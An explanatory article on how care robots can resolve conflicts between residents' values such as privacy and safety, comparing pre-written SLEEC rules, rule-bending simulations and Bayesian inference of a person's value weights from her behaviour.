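# How Robots Can Infer Which Value a Person Would Put First

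## What is a value conflict for a robot, and why does the answer depend on the person?

Robots that help in homes and care settings can affect people's privacy, dignity, safety, wellbeing and freedom to decide for themselves. Often no single action protects all of these values, and people differ on which should take priority. One response is to have the robot use what a particular person does and says to estimate which trade-off that person would choose, then act on that estimate in new situations. This approach is part of human-robot interaction (HRI), the study of how people and robots deal with each other, and takes much of its mathematics from economics and machine learning.

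In *A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2022) describe a robot that follows an elderly woman and monitors her with a camera. She lets it into the bathroom while she brushes her teeth, but tells it to stay out when she bathes or uses the toilet. Suppose she lives alone and these private visits last 10 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 5, so about two in three take between 5 and 15 minutes. One afternoon she tells the robot not to follow her and closes the door, and after twenty minutes she has not come out.

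### Values, norms and preferences

A value is something a person considers important across many situations. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz's definition of values as beliefs, tied to emotion, that motivate people to pursue goals such as independence or justice. People are not always aware of their values, but the values still shape their decisions, most of all when two of them conflict. Abbo and colleagues eventually adopt a looser account from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon because it puts fewer constraints on what can count as a value between a person and a machine. In Scanlon's account, to call something good is to say that it has other features that give us reasons to treat it in a certain way.

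Norms are more specific than values. Li, Milani and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures*, describe norms as guidelines for behaviour that most members of a community acknowledge. Knocking before you open a bathroom door is a norm, and privacy is the value behind it.

A preference is one person's ranking of the options in one situation, and it can differ from what she values on reflection. A resident who has slipped and is sitting half-dressed on the floor may prefer, out of embarrassment, that nobody comes in, but she may wish the next day that somebody had.

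In a value conflict, every available action serves one value but compromises another. The bathroom is one example, and Ramanayake and Nallur give several more. In one, a robot monitors a patient at night from across the room because the patient does not consent to close-up filming during sleep. The picture is poor from there, and the robot detects no movement for some time. It can keep its distance and remain uncertain about the patient's condition, or it can move closer to the bed. In another, a robot reminds a patient to take a medicine, but the patient doesn't take it. The robot can log the missed dose or tell a doctor, and the right choice seems to depend heavily on whether the medicine is a painkiller or something the patient could die without.

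Ramanayake and Nallur think several courses of action may be justifiable and do not prescribe one. They ask only that the choice be deliberate and explicit, so that the robot's behaviour surprises nobody. They also point out that the conflict depends on what the robot can do. A robot that can alert a care worker can look after the patient without going into the room, but needless alerts take the care worker away from someone who may need help more.

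### What the values mean in a home

Abbo and colleagues reviewed HRI research published between 2006 and 2023, narrowing 2,079 database records to 43 papers. They presented the list of values they found there to six experts in the ethics and philosophy of technology. The final list had eight values, divided into 26 narrower topics.

Privacy has the most topics. Some concern what data the robot records, who gets to see it, and whether bystanders agreed. Another, called intimacy, concerns the robot's presence. A machine that is always in the room can make people uncomfortable and change how they behave, even when it isn't monitoring anything. Switching off the camera in the bathroom would therefore only partly help.

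Dignity is the respect due to every human being, together with a person's image of herself. A robot can offend against it by pretending to have feelings. It can also do so just by helping, since an elderly person may find it humiliating to have a machine instead of a human carer for personal tasks. Abbo and colleagues note that this varies across cultures, and it presumably also varies between people within the same culture.

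They place safety and wellbeing together under the heading of welfare, with safety as the physical side and wellbeing as the mental side: a chance to confide in someone, advice, support. By safety they mean mainly that the robot must not injure anyone. The bathroom calls for the broader sense on Li and colleagues' list, where safety means protecting people from danger, whatever the danger comes from. (Ramanayake and Nallur use "well-being" for body and mind alike, so the same word covers different ground in the two papers.)

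Autonomy also needs a careful definition. Abbo and colleagues use the word only for freedom of thought, which a robot can undermine by manipulating someone or encouraging emotional dependence. They call physical freedom "agency", which a robot violates by forcing or restraining a person. Ramanayake and Nallur use "autonomy" more broadly, to mean that the resident decides for herself and the robot respects her decision. This broader sense is more useful for the order to stay out of the bathroom, which involves some of both kinds of freedom.

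So her instruction protects her privacy, dignity and autonomy, while the silence behind the door raises a concern about safety. A list of values can help a designer identify what is in conflict, but not decide which value comes first, because the list isn't ranked. This list is also based on a narrow set of 43 papers. They come from authors in North America and Western Europe, 24 of them deal with healthcare, and only one is mainly about the home.

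### The conflict as a weighted sum

To choose between actions, a robot needs the priorities in a form it can calculate with. The simplest is a weighted sum:

U(a) = w₁ · s₁(a) + w₂ · s₂(a) + … + wₙ · sₙ(a)

Here a is an action, and sᵢ(a) is a score for how well that action serves value i. The value weight wᵢ is how much that value counts against the others in the person's choices. The robot calculates U for each action and takes the one with the highest total. A person's value profile is the full set of her weights as the robot represents them.

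Twenty minutes in, the robot has called through the door and heard nothing. It can keep waiting, phone a neighbour who has a key, or go in. Each action gets a score on just two values, privacy and safety, from −10 (does the value great damage) to +10 (serves it fully). Resident A gives privacy a weight of 0.6 and safety 0.4; resident B gives privacy 0.2 and safety 0.8. The scores and weights are invented for illustration.

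| Action | Privacy score | Safety score | U for resident A | U for resident B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep waiting | +6 | −4 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Phone the neighbour | −2 | +6 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| Go in | −8 | +9 | −1.2 | 5.6 |

For resident A, the robot should wait, because 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × (−4) = 2.0 is the highest total in her column. For resident B, it should go in, where the highest total is 0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × 9 = 5.6. The two cases differ only in the weights. For anyone whose privacy weight is between about 0.33 and 0.56, with the remaining weight on safety, a third action is best, which is to phone the neighbour.

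Now suppose the robot hears a thud. Waiting has become much more dangerous, so its safety score drops from −4 to −9. If the other scores stay the same, resident A's total for waiting falls to 0, below the phone call's 1.2, so she now prefers the call even though her weights have not changed. This is the main reason to estimate weights. If they are reasonably stable, a robot can use them in a situation it has never seen her in, where a record of her past preferences would be no help.

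The totals depend on the scores as much as on the weights, and the scores include guesses about facts. If the resident's visits follow a bell curve, about one in 44 lasts twenty minutes or more with nothing wrong. At six bathroom visits a day, that is roughly one harmless twenty-minute visit a week. Whoever sets the safety score for waiting has to judge how likely it is that the current visit is one of these. The weights also have no meaning apart from the scale of the scores. Doubling every safety score and halving the safety weight leaves all the totals unchanged, so "she gives privacy 0.6" is a fact about her only once someone has defined a point of privacy.

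A larger assumption, which plenty of people would dispute, is that the values can be traded against each other. In a weighted sum, a big enough gain in safety makes up for any loss of privacy or dignity. Someone who thinks dignity should never be traded would want a flat prohibition instead of a weight, and that is a serious objection to the whole approach. The sum also counts each value separately, as if how much a person minds an intrusion had nothing to do with how much danger she is in. Many people who guard their privacy fiercely would probably stop caring about it if they broke a hip.

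### How differently people weigh the same values

If everyone weighted values similarly, a manufacturer could measure those weights once and use the result for every customer. The survey by Li and colleagues, which includes a bathroom scenario, is a fair test of whether people's weights are that similar.

Researchers wrote 15 household scenarios in which two or three norms conflict, and had people rate each possible robot action from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). After they removed unfinished and careless responses, 301 participants in the United States and 435 in China remained. Scenario details varied at random between participants, so one person might read about a mild allergy and another about a severe one. In the bathroom scenario, a pipe bursts or a fire breaks out while you are inside, and the robot can enter without knocking to protect you or knock first to protect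 your privacy.

The table gives mean ratings with standard deviations, and the share of the variation in ratings that the participants' country accounts for.

| What the robot should do | United States | China | Share due to country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barge into the bathroom | 5.35 ± 1.86 | 4.56 ± 1.96 | 3.9% |
| Knock first | 4.32 ± 2.00 | 4.79 ± 1.77 | 1.5% |
| Ask the owner for missing payment details | 5.97 ± 1.14 | 5.35 ± 1.38 | 5.2% |
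| Take the details from past purchases | 3.72 ± 1.98 | 4.47 ± 1.79 | 3.7% |
| Be tactful about someone's outfit | 3.94 ± 2.00 | 5.14 ± 1.57 | 10.0% |
| Say nothing about a guest's possible allergy | 1.66 ± 0.98 | 4.21 ± 1.87 | 39.0% |

The countries did differ, as Li and colleagues stress. On average, the Americans wanted the robot to barge in, and the Chinese participants leaned slightly towards knocking. But a resident's country tells a robot very little about what she herself wants at the bathroom door. The standard deviations are close to two points on a seven-point scale, and country explains under 4% of the variation in the ratings for barging in. On a rough bell-curve approximation, a randomly chosen Chinese participant would be keener on barging in than a randomly chosen American nearly four times out of ten.

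The type of danger mattered more than the country. People were more willing to have the robot go straight in for a fire than for a burst pipe, and that difference explains about 10% of the variation. The weighted sum can represent this, since a fire lowers the safety score of any delay, but we can't tell from the ratings whether people changed their scores or their weights.

The allergy scenario, which has by far the largest gap between the countries, is ambiguous in the same way. Li and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because food allergies are less common in Asia and people there take them less seriously. If so, the two groups may weigh a guest's safety in much the same way but disagree about how dangerous the dish is. A robot would then be wrong to infer from the gap that Chinese participants care less about safety.

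The survey is limited as evidence about residents like the one in the bathroom. Its participants were online survey-takers with an average age of about 41 in the American group and 31 in the Chinese group, so some of the apparent cultural difference may be due to age. They were imagining a robot, not living with one. In both bathroom options the robot ends up inside the room, and nobody had told it to stay out. Some of the spread in the ratings must also come from how people use rating scales, and some from half of the participants picturing a fire. Even after allowing generously for all this, people within each country still disagree a lot, and the resident's family or carers may disagree with her too.

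### Where the weights could come from

In late 2026 home robots are on sale but far from independent. According to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), 1X sells its humanoid NEO for about $20,000, and a remote operator in a VR headset controls it. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that Figure says its humanoids completed 56% of trials of household tasks, such as folding towels and making beds, in 30 unfamiliar homes.

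A person controlling the robot can judge when to open the bathroom door, but is also another stranger who can see into the house. A robot that works alone needs another way to determine how much weight to give each value.

The manufacturer or the care home can set one value profile for everybody at design time. The advantage is that people can inspect the choice before the robot arrives. Ramanayake and Nallur imagine care homes comparing how robots handle their scenarios and picking the one that fits the home's own principles. But given the variation Li and colleagues found, any single profile will be wrong for many of the people who have to live with it. Even a separate profile for each country would leave nearly all of the variation over the bathroom door unaccounted for.

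Or the robot can ask the resident, which is direct and treats her as the authority on her own life. But people can't foresee every situation, and they don't always know how they rank their own values until two of them conflict. The resident in the bathroom had told the robot what she wanted, but she was most likely thinking of an ordinary visit when she said it.

The remaining way is to infer the weights at run time, while the robot is working with the person. Suppose that for a month she has turned its camera to the wall every evening but has let it stand close by whenever she climbs the stairs. Both habits are evidence of how she weighs privacy against safety. Although neither involves bathrooms, the robot can use that evidence to decide what to do when the bathroom door has stayed shut for twenty minutes.

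## How far can rules written in advance settle the conflict?

A manufacturer that does not want its robot to guess people's values can decide beforehand what the robot should do in each kind of conflict. One well-developed way to write down these decisions is the SLEEC rule, which encodes a social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norm in machine-readable form. Each rule says "when this happens, do that", often with one or more defeaters, which are "unless" clauses that switch the rule off or change what it requires. "When the resident tells you to stay out of a room, stay out, unless you hear her fall" would be a SLEEC rule with one defeater.

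### From a principle to a rule

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) sets out a five-stage process for producing these rules. Its running example is ALMI, a prototype care robot for someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments. ALMI helps the user cook a pasta dish, and it calls emergency support if it finds the user lying on the floor or a smoke alarm goes off.

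The developers first list what the robot can perceive and do. This list affects which norms matter, because a camera raises privacy questions that a robot without one does not face. The norms can also add capabilities to the list. For example, ALMI can check whether a fallen user agrees to a call for help, because otherwise it could not respect a refusal.

Ethicists, lawyers, engineers, regulators and users turn broad principles into rules. A robot can't detect autonomy, so they pick a stand-in it can detect. For ALMI, the stand-in is assent, which the robot registers through voice recognition. The stand-in can leave out a lot. Someone who says "no, don't fuss" from the bathroom floor may be making a considered choice or may be concussed, and the robot records the same answer either way.

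In the remaining three stages, the team checks the rules for problems, builds them into the robot, and verifies that the design obeys them. If a stage fails and returning to an earlier one does not help, the team cancels the robot, which Calinescu and colleagues consider a good outcome.

Even the word "unless" needs care. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, work out its logic with a rule for a nursing home. When the user asks the robot to open the curtains, it opens them, unless she is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them after all. They argue that "unless she is undressed" only settles what happens when she is dressed. The "in which case" part has to supply the rest. In logic the rule becomes three conditionals:

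- If she asks and is dressed, open the curtains.
- If she asks, is undressed and is not highly distressed, keep them closed and explain.
- If she asks, is undressed and is highly distressed, open them.

A later clause applies only if the conditions of all the earlier ones hold too, so the order of the clauses is part of the rule. The order also ranks the values the same way for everybody. Privacy overrides the resident's request, and severe distress overrides privacy. A resident who would rather be severely distressed than have the neighbours see her naked will get the wrong result whenever the two conflict.

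### A person on the floor

Two of ALMI's rules deal with emergencies. R2 requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. R3 requires it to call within four minutes of finding a person on the floor, unless the person does not assent. In that case, it must not call for four minutes.

Both rules look sensible separately. Calinescu and colleagues show how a tool that searches for pairs of rules a robot cannot always obey together exposes a clash between them. Suppose the user falls and refuses a call, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. Under R2 the robot has to call by minute three, but under R3 it may not call until minute four. Their suggested repair is to shorten the ban to one minute, so that it always runs out before the two-minute deadline. (The printed rule has a four-minute ban and their explanation of the clash mentions three minutes, but the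 rules conflict either way.)

A second tool, which checks the whole set of rules against the robot's purpose, finds a more serious problem. An unconscious person cannot assent, so under R3 the robot would treat her like someone who had refused. It would never call for help for an unresponsive person on the floor, who needs it most. The tool can find this kind of gap only if somebody has already specified that the robot must be able to make such a call.

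The repaired rule, R3′, contains both changes. When the robot finds a person on the floor, it calls emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent *and is responsive*, in which case it does not call for one minute. To follow this rule, the robot needs a new ability to tell whether someone is responsive, for instance by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reaction.

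R3′ closes the gap, but it also changes the trade-off between autonomy and safety. Under R3, a clear-headed person's refusal kept the robot from calling for four minutes. Under R3′ it does so for only one minute, after which the rule neither requires nor forbids a call. The designers have shortened this protection in every fall to deal with the rare case where a smoke alarm sounds just after the person falls. They could instead have kept the four-minute ban and let a smoke alarm override a refusal, and Calinescu and colleagues mention a priority of that kind when they describe the robot's run-time controls. Both repairs are consistent, so a consistency check gives no reason to prefer either.

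R3′ would not help the resident in the bathroom, because the robot has to detect a person on the floor before the rule applies, and she has shut it out. She would need a rule with a different trigger, such as a door that has stayed closed for a certain number of minutes. By the earlier estimate, a limit of 15 minutes would produce about one false alarm a day, 20 minutes about one a week, and 25 minutes about one every four months. But a longer limit would also leave her on the floor longer if she had fallen. Somebody would have to choose the limit, and a person who puts privacy first would probably choose a different one from a person who puts safety first.

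In the last stage, the team tests a model of the robot's design against the rules. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design in which the robot keeps fetching pasta ingredients before it deals with a fall. The verification tool produces a sequence of events in which the call goes out more than four minutes after the fall, so the engineers have to revise the design.

### Who decides when somebody refuses medicine

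Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, apply the same kind of rule to a user who refuses a medicine. They map the problem with a decision ladder, a diagram from research on how people make decisions in real working conditions.

The left side of the ladder runs up from the first signal to an understanding of the situation. A timer goes off, the robot tells the user that her medicine is due, she refuses, and the robot finds out whether the medicine is critical to her health. At the top, somebody compares the options with the goals, here preventing harm and respecting her autonomy. The right side runs down from the chosen goal to the tasks and procedures that the robot carries out.

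Townsend and colleagues leave the lower rungs of the ladder to the robot and reserve the top for people such as doctors, carers and patients, because they think robots cannot yet do that kind of reasoning. They state that people make the moral choice, which is "merely executed by the agent". Once they add defeaters for urgency and repeated refusals, the ladder yields four rules.

| Medicine | Circumstance | What the robot does |
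|---|---|---|
| Critical | Urgent, such as an inhaler | Administers it and calls support immediately |
| Critical | Less urgent, such as an antibiotic | Holds off for two hours, then administers it and calls support |
| Not critical | Fewer than ten refusals in a row | Does not administer it, and counts the refusal |
| Not critical | Ten refusals in a row | Calls support and resets the count |

Rules like these avoid one weakness of the weighted sum, because they can make the weight of her refusal depend on how critical the medicine is. Townsend and colleagues cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who argued that the reasons for and against an act often cannot simply be added together.

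The translation into code also shows how a rule can go wrong without contradicting any other rule. In the plain-English version, the two-hour delay covers critical medicines of moderate or low urgency. The code applies it only to low urgency, so the robot would have to act within a minute for a moderately urgent medicine. A search for conflicts would not catch this error because the code is consistent, so someone has to compare the code with the intended rule.

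The rule for critical and urgent medicine is also the most contestable. In many countries, doctors may not treat a competent adult who refuses, even to save her life, but the rule has no defeater for such a refusal. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee finding every defeater. They had also not yet gathered the views of the doctors, carers and patients whom they rank highest, so the four rules illustrate the method and do not record those people's considered judgement.

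When those people do choose, Townsend and colleagues want them to reason behind the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", as if they did not know which position in society they would occupy. This is a good way to get rules that are fair to people in general but a poor way to learn what one patient wants, since the veil hides facts about her, such as whether she has refused the same drug for years because of how it affects her.

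### Keeping the robot to its rules

A robot also has to obey the rules while it is working. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built a separate software layer for this, called SLEEC@run.time, which they describe in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*. The layer monitors the conditions in the rules, works out which obligation applies, and overrides the robot's planned actions.

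They tested it with nine rules for a robot that helps diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. In all 750 simulated cases, each with randomly chosen conditions, the software selected the obligation the rules required, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. They also demonstrated one rule on ARI, a real humanoid robot. This is good evidence that a robot can follow such rules quickly and reliably, but not that the rules are right. Four academics with expertise in SLEEC rules reviewed them, but no patients did.

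De Sanctis and colleagues ran a rule on the robot ARI for patients who do fewer repetitions of an exercise than expected. The robot first encourages the patient. If it has already encouraged her, it asks through its screen how she wants to go on, and if she also has physical problems from the exercise, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. Since each step depends on the ones before it, a patient who stopped because her knee hurts will hear encouragement first. The researchers chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and they leave severe problems to the robot's other software. The choice is defensible, but some patients would want the robot to respond to physical problems first.

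In *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) propose another method, CO-SLEEC, which builds the rules into the robot's tasks. Each "unless" clause becomes a layer of the program that switches on when its condition holds. If someone who is undressed asks the robot to open the curtains, it runs the "refuse and explain" version of the task instead of the ordinary one. The paper describes the design but reports no test results.

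### A robot that may break a rule

A robot's rules will sometimes fit the situation badly, however reliably it follows them. In *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2023) let a robot break a rule on purpose when that would benefit someone. They take this idea, called pro-social rule bending, from research on how people behave in organisations and test it on the bathroom case.

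The simulated home is a grid of 13 by 13 squares, and time passes in 30-second steps. The robot can see three squares away but not through walls. It can stay outside the bathroom, go in, or go to its charging station. It cannot knock, call through the door or phone anyone, so the simulation leaves out the milder options that most people would try first.

Ramanayake and Nallur compare three versions of the robot. The first only follows rules. When told not to follow the resident into a room, it must stay out until the resident lifts the order. It must also move away when told to, and it may not go to charge while it has more than 25% of its battery left.

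The second version adds up scores for three values and picks the action with the highest total:

- Autonomy scores 1 if the robot obeys an instruction, 0 if there is none, −0.7 if it disobeys and −1 if it physically restrains the resident.
- Wellbeing scores 0.7 if the robot goes to where it last saw her. For any other action, the score falls the longer she is out of sight.
- Availability, which means having enough battery to be of use, falls from 1 with a full battery to 0 at 10% and −1 when it is empty. Going to charge gets a bonus when the battery is low.

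The formula for the falling wellbeing score is

W = 2 / (1 + exp(k · (T − m − s) / 2)) − 1

where T is the time since the robot lost sight of her, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of her bathroom visits, all counted in steps. The number k depends on her health and on how many emergencies she has had. For a healthy resident with no past emergencies, W starts at about 0.7, reaches zero after 15 minutes and then sinks towards −1. The second robot gives autonomy and wellbeing equal weight.

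The third version, which can bend rules, calculates the same scores, then looks up the most similar situations in a collection of expert opinions that an experienced elder-care practitioner had validated. It also has a "character", set by hand on a scale from 1 to 10, with wellbeing at 9, autonomy at 3 and availability at 3. Ramanayake and Nallur use these numbers to set thresholds for the scores, not as weights to multiply by. The robot favours breaking a rule only when the expert opinion and its character both support it.

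The published results count steps from the start of the run, when the resident is still on her way to the bathroom. Ramanayake and Nallur describe step 43 as roughly the point where her visit has lasted the mean length plus one standard deviation, a total of 30 steps, so she must go in at about step 13. The times below are counted from that step, so they are approximate.

| Case | Her visit | Rule-following robot | Score-adding robot | Rule-bending robot |
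|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary visit | 10 min | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| 2. She never comes out | No end | Stays out | Goes in after 129 min | Goes in after 15 min |
| 3. Long but harmless visit | 20 min | Stays out | Stays out | Goes in after 15 min |
| 4. Battery at 8% | 10 min | Leaves to charge after 6 to 7 min | Leaves to charge before she goes in, returns, then repeats this | Leaves to charge after 6 to 7 min, heads back after 17 min |
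| 5. Three past emergencies | 10 min | Stays out | Goes in after 35 min | Goes in after 5 min |

In case 2, the rule-following robot would leave her on the floor indefinitely. Ramanayake and Nallur deliberately gave it incomplete rules because real rulebooks are incomplete too. But a single defeater with a 15-minute limit would have sent it in as early as the rule-bending robot went in, so the case illustrates the harm a missing defeater can do more than a weakness of rules in general.

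The score-adding robot waits for more than two hours because of how it scores the two options. Going in lowers autonomy by 1.7 points, from 1 to −0.7. It can raise wellbeing by at most 1.7 points, from −1 to 0.7, and wellbeing never quite falls to −1. With equal weights, the total for going in therefore gets extremely close to the total for staying out but never exceeds it, and the robot presumably moved once the difference was too small for the program to register. The length of the wait depends almost entirely on the relative weight of the two values, which nobody had measured. If wellbeing counted a fifth more than autonomy, the robot would go in after about half an hour under the same formulas. At a ratio of nine to three, it would go in after about 13 minutes.

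In Case 3, the rule-bending robot walks in on a resident who is fine and would have come out five minutes later. Ramanayake and Nallur say that it violates her autonomy "without any gain" and that the other two robots did better. They attribute the mistake to the robot's limited view, a problem no robot outside a closed door can avoid entirely. But one case doesn't show how often the mistake would happen. With the pattern of visits assumed earlier, a robot that goes in after 15 minutes would disobey her about once a day, and she would soon start locking the door.

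Ramanayake and Nallur treat case 5 as a success, because the robot took her history into account. Yet she is in the bathroom for only ten minutes in this case as well, and nothing in its description suggests that she is hurt. The robot goes in after about five, which is half the length of an average visit. Around five in six of her visits last longer than that, so her order to stay out would hardly ever hold. (The 35 minutes for the score-adding robot can't belong to a ten-minute visit, and presumably come from a run in which she stayed longer.)

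The wellbeing formula can't explain the early entry either. Past emergencies make the curve steeper around the 15-minute mark, which raises the score for waiting before then, so the collected expert opinions are the likelier cause. Poor health makes the curve flatter, so once a frail resident is overdue, the robot's wellbeing score for her falls more slowly than it would for a healthy resident, when it should surely fall faster. Ramanayake and Nallur warn that they made these formulas for the simulator and that a real robot would need better ones.

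The rule-bending robot gets its best result in Case 4. The score-adding robot leaves to recharge immediately, before the resident has reached the bathroom. The rule-bending robot stays near her for as long as it can, and goes to look for her once it has enough charge. The rule-following robot stays just as long but doesn't check on her afterwards.

### What a rule can and cannot contain

Despite these problems, some rules are worth keeping in any care robot. A resident or her family can read a rule before the robot arrives and know what it will do, which is harder with a collection of expert cases and thresholds. Developers can also find a fault like the one in R3 before anyone falls. And a rule can prohibit something absolutely, as someone who refuses to trade dignity for other benefits would want. For example, a robot with a rule against ever filming in the bathroom won't film there, however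 large the estimated benefits.

More rules would help with some of the failures, but Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance. Even if the rules did, differences between people would still be a problem. Calinescu and colleagues write that an individual user's preferences "may remain unknown until deployment", and list adapting to those preferences at run time among the open challenges.

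De Sanctis and colleagues point out that rules in SLEEC@run.time can be changed for an individual user without changing the rest of the robot. For example, the robot could raise the alarm after 12 minutes of silence behind the bathroom door for one resident and after 30 for another. The software would enforce either limit equally well, but a person or the robot would first have to find out which one each resident would want.

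## How can a robot work out which trade-off a person prefers?

Asking a resident is the obvious way to find out which limit she would want. A robot can also infer it from what she does, which takes some mathematics and many assumptions.

### Asking before the conflict comes up

In *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, Misselhorn (2019) plans a care robot that asks its user in advance about conflicts between values. Researchers first interview older people about the values that matter to them in care, then write everyday scenarios in which those values clash. In one, the robot has to decide how often and how obtrusively to check on someone who isn't moving. In another, it could monitor the user's health constantly and report to a hospital, but the user would lose some privacy.

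When the robot arrives, it starts with a training phase in which it presents the scenarios on a screen. The user picks an option for each, and the software builds her value profile from the answers. If she ranks autonomy high and doesn't worry much about accidents, the robot checks on her less obtrusively. After training, she can rate the robot's real decisions, and it keeps adjusting the profile.

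Misselhorn objects to an earlier design by Anderson and Anderson, which relied on the judgement of ethics experts. She argues that ethicists agree with each other much less than experts in other fields do, and that a system built on their views can't adapt to an individual patient. But a user's own answers can also mislead. An old person who feels useless may say that she doesn't deserve much help. Misselhorn proposes discussing such answers in interviews and focus groups, which researchers can do while designing the scenarios, whereas the screen in the living room only records what the user picks.

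The plan covers physically frail people who live at home but can still make basic decisions about their lives. Nobody had built such a system when Misselhorn wrote, so she had no evidence on how well answers to scenarios predict what people want in a real conflict. She also mentions that people may judge a scenario differently depending on whether it is about themselves or someone else.

Today a language model can conduct the interview. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), the model receives examples of tasks that a kitchen and home robot will face and may send the user a limited number of messages. It then turns the conversation into a numbered list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold, never hot." Asking takes much less work this way because nobody has to write the questions. The rules work well for drinks, but "always stay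 out" of the bathroom has the missing-defeater problem again, because it leaves open how much danger would change her mind.

### Working back from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a goal as a numerical reward, and the software learns behaviour that earns a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for the goals and weights that would explain it. Here the reward is the weighted sum U from the first section.

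Suppose that each evening the resident can switch the robot's camera off or leave it on. The robot's reasoning has five steps:

1. List the options she had, which here are "off" and "on".
2. Describe each option by its features, meaning the properties that might matter to her. "Off" scores 1 for privacy and 0 for safety, and "on" scores 0 for privacy and 1 for safety.
3. List the value weights she might have, and give each a prior probability. Say her privacy weight w is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, all equally likely, and her safety weight is 1 − w.
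4. For each possible weight, calculate how likely she would have been to do what she did.
5. Use Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the weights that made her behaviour more likely.

The fourth step needs a model of how people choose. If the robot assumed that she always picks the best option by her own weights, a single careless evening could rule out the truth. The usual model allows for mistakes:

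P(c | w) = exp(β · U(c)) / [the sum of exp(β · U) over all her options]

The probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to exp(β times its utility to her). The number β is her choice consistency. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she picks the best option almost every time. For any β in between, she is more likely to make a mistake when two options are almost equally good than when one is far better.

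Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, note that psychologists and economists use this model widely. They also derive it by assuming that a person settles for an option that is good enough. The worse the options she is willing to accept, the lower her β.

The fifth step is Bayes' rule:

P(w | c) = P(c | w) · P(w) / [the sum of P(c | w) · P(w) over all the possible weights]

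Let β be 3. If her privacy weight is 0.8, "off" has a utility of 0.8 and "on" has 0.2, so she switches the camera off with probability exp(2.4) / (exp(2.4) + exp(0.6)), or about 0.86. That probability is 0.50 for a weight of 0.5 and 0.14 for a weight of 0.2. She switches the camera off two evenings in a row.

| Privacy weight w | Chance of "off" | Prior | After one "off" | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
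| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

After two evenings the robot has almost ruled out the lowest weight, but there is still a one in four chance that she cares equally about both values. If she leaves the camera on the third evening, the probabilities become 0.07, 0.51 and 0.42, which makes the middle weight the most likely.

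These figures depend on β. With β = 1, the first "off" would raise the probability of the highest weight to only 0.43, because the robot would attribute more of her behaviour to chance. With β = 10, it would rise to 0.67, and the probability of the lowest weight would be near zero. β is rarely known and is hard to estimate separately from the weights.

Real problems involve more than two values, weights of any size, and a long series of actions instead of one switch. Jeon and colleagues point out that the full calculation is often intractable, so researchers approximate it or compute only the single set of weights that fits best. A care robot using the second shortcut would report a privacy weight of 0.8 and leave out the one in four chance that the person weighs privacy and safety equally.

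### From the camera to the bathroom door

The robot can now predict what she would want in a conflict it has never seen her deal with. For example, it can predict her choice among the three actions from the first section, twenty minutes after she closed the bathroom door. Their scores ran from −10 to +10, so the robot first converts them to the camera's scale of 0 to 1. For each possible weight, it uses the choice model to calculate how likely she would be to choose each action. It then averages the results, counting each in proportion to the probability of its weight.

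| Action | Privacy | Safety | Predicted choice before any evidence | After two evenings of "off" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep waiting | 0.80 | 0.30 | 34% | 49% |
| Phone the neighbour | 0.40 | 0.80 | 35% | 31% |
| Go in | 0.10 | 0.95 | 31% | 20% |

The 49% for waiting, for instance, is 0.02 × 15% + 0.25 × 32% + 0.73 × 56%. Before the two flicks of the switch, the three options were almost equally likely. Waiting is now the clear favourite, although the robot's estimate still leaves a 51% chance that she would want something else.

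The prediction assumes that a point of privacy matters equally in both places. Someone might switch the camera off in the evening because she dislikes strangers seeing what she watches on television, but not mind a machine seeing her on the bathroom floor. The weighted sum also limits how strongly the robot can react to danger. If it hears a thud and the safety score for waiting falls from 0.30 to 0.05, the prediction for waiting drops only from 49% to 44%. Most people would surely change their minds more than that.

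### Commands, refusals and corrections

A resident shows what she wants in many ways besides switching a camera off. Jeon and colleagues argue that the same mathematics covers most of them. The designer has to specify the options the resident was choosing from, then translate each into something the robot could do, because only the robot's possible behaviour has a score. The table applies their approach to the home.

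| What she does | What she could have done | What the robot can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the robot back from her armchair | Left it there, or pushed it a different distance | The new distance suits her better |
| Refuses its arm on the stairs | Taken it | She would rather climb alone, despite the risk |
| Switches it off as it rolls into the bedroom | Let it carry on | She prefers a robot standing still to what it was about to do |
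| Says "don't follow me" | Said something else, or nothing | She prefers behaviour that fits those words to behaviour that fits the alternatives |

When a person presses the off switch, a robot can compare standing still with its planned route and learn that the person considered the route worse. If it treated the switch only as a command to stop, it would learn nothing and would roll into the bedroom again the next day.

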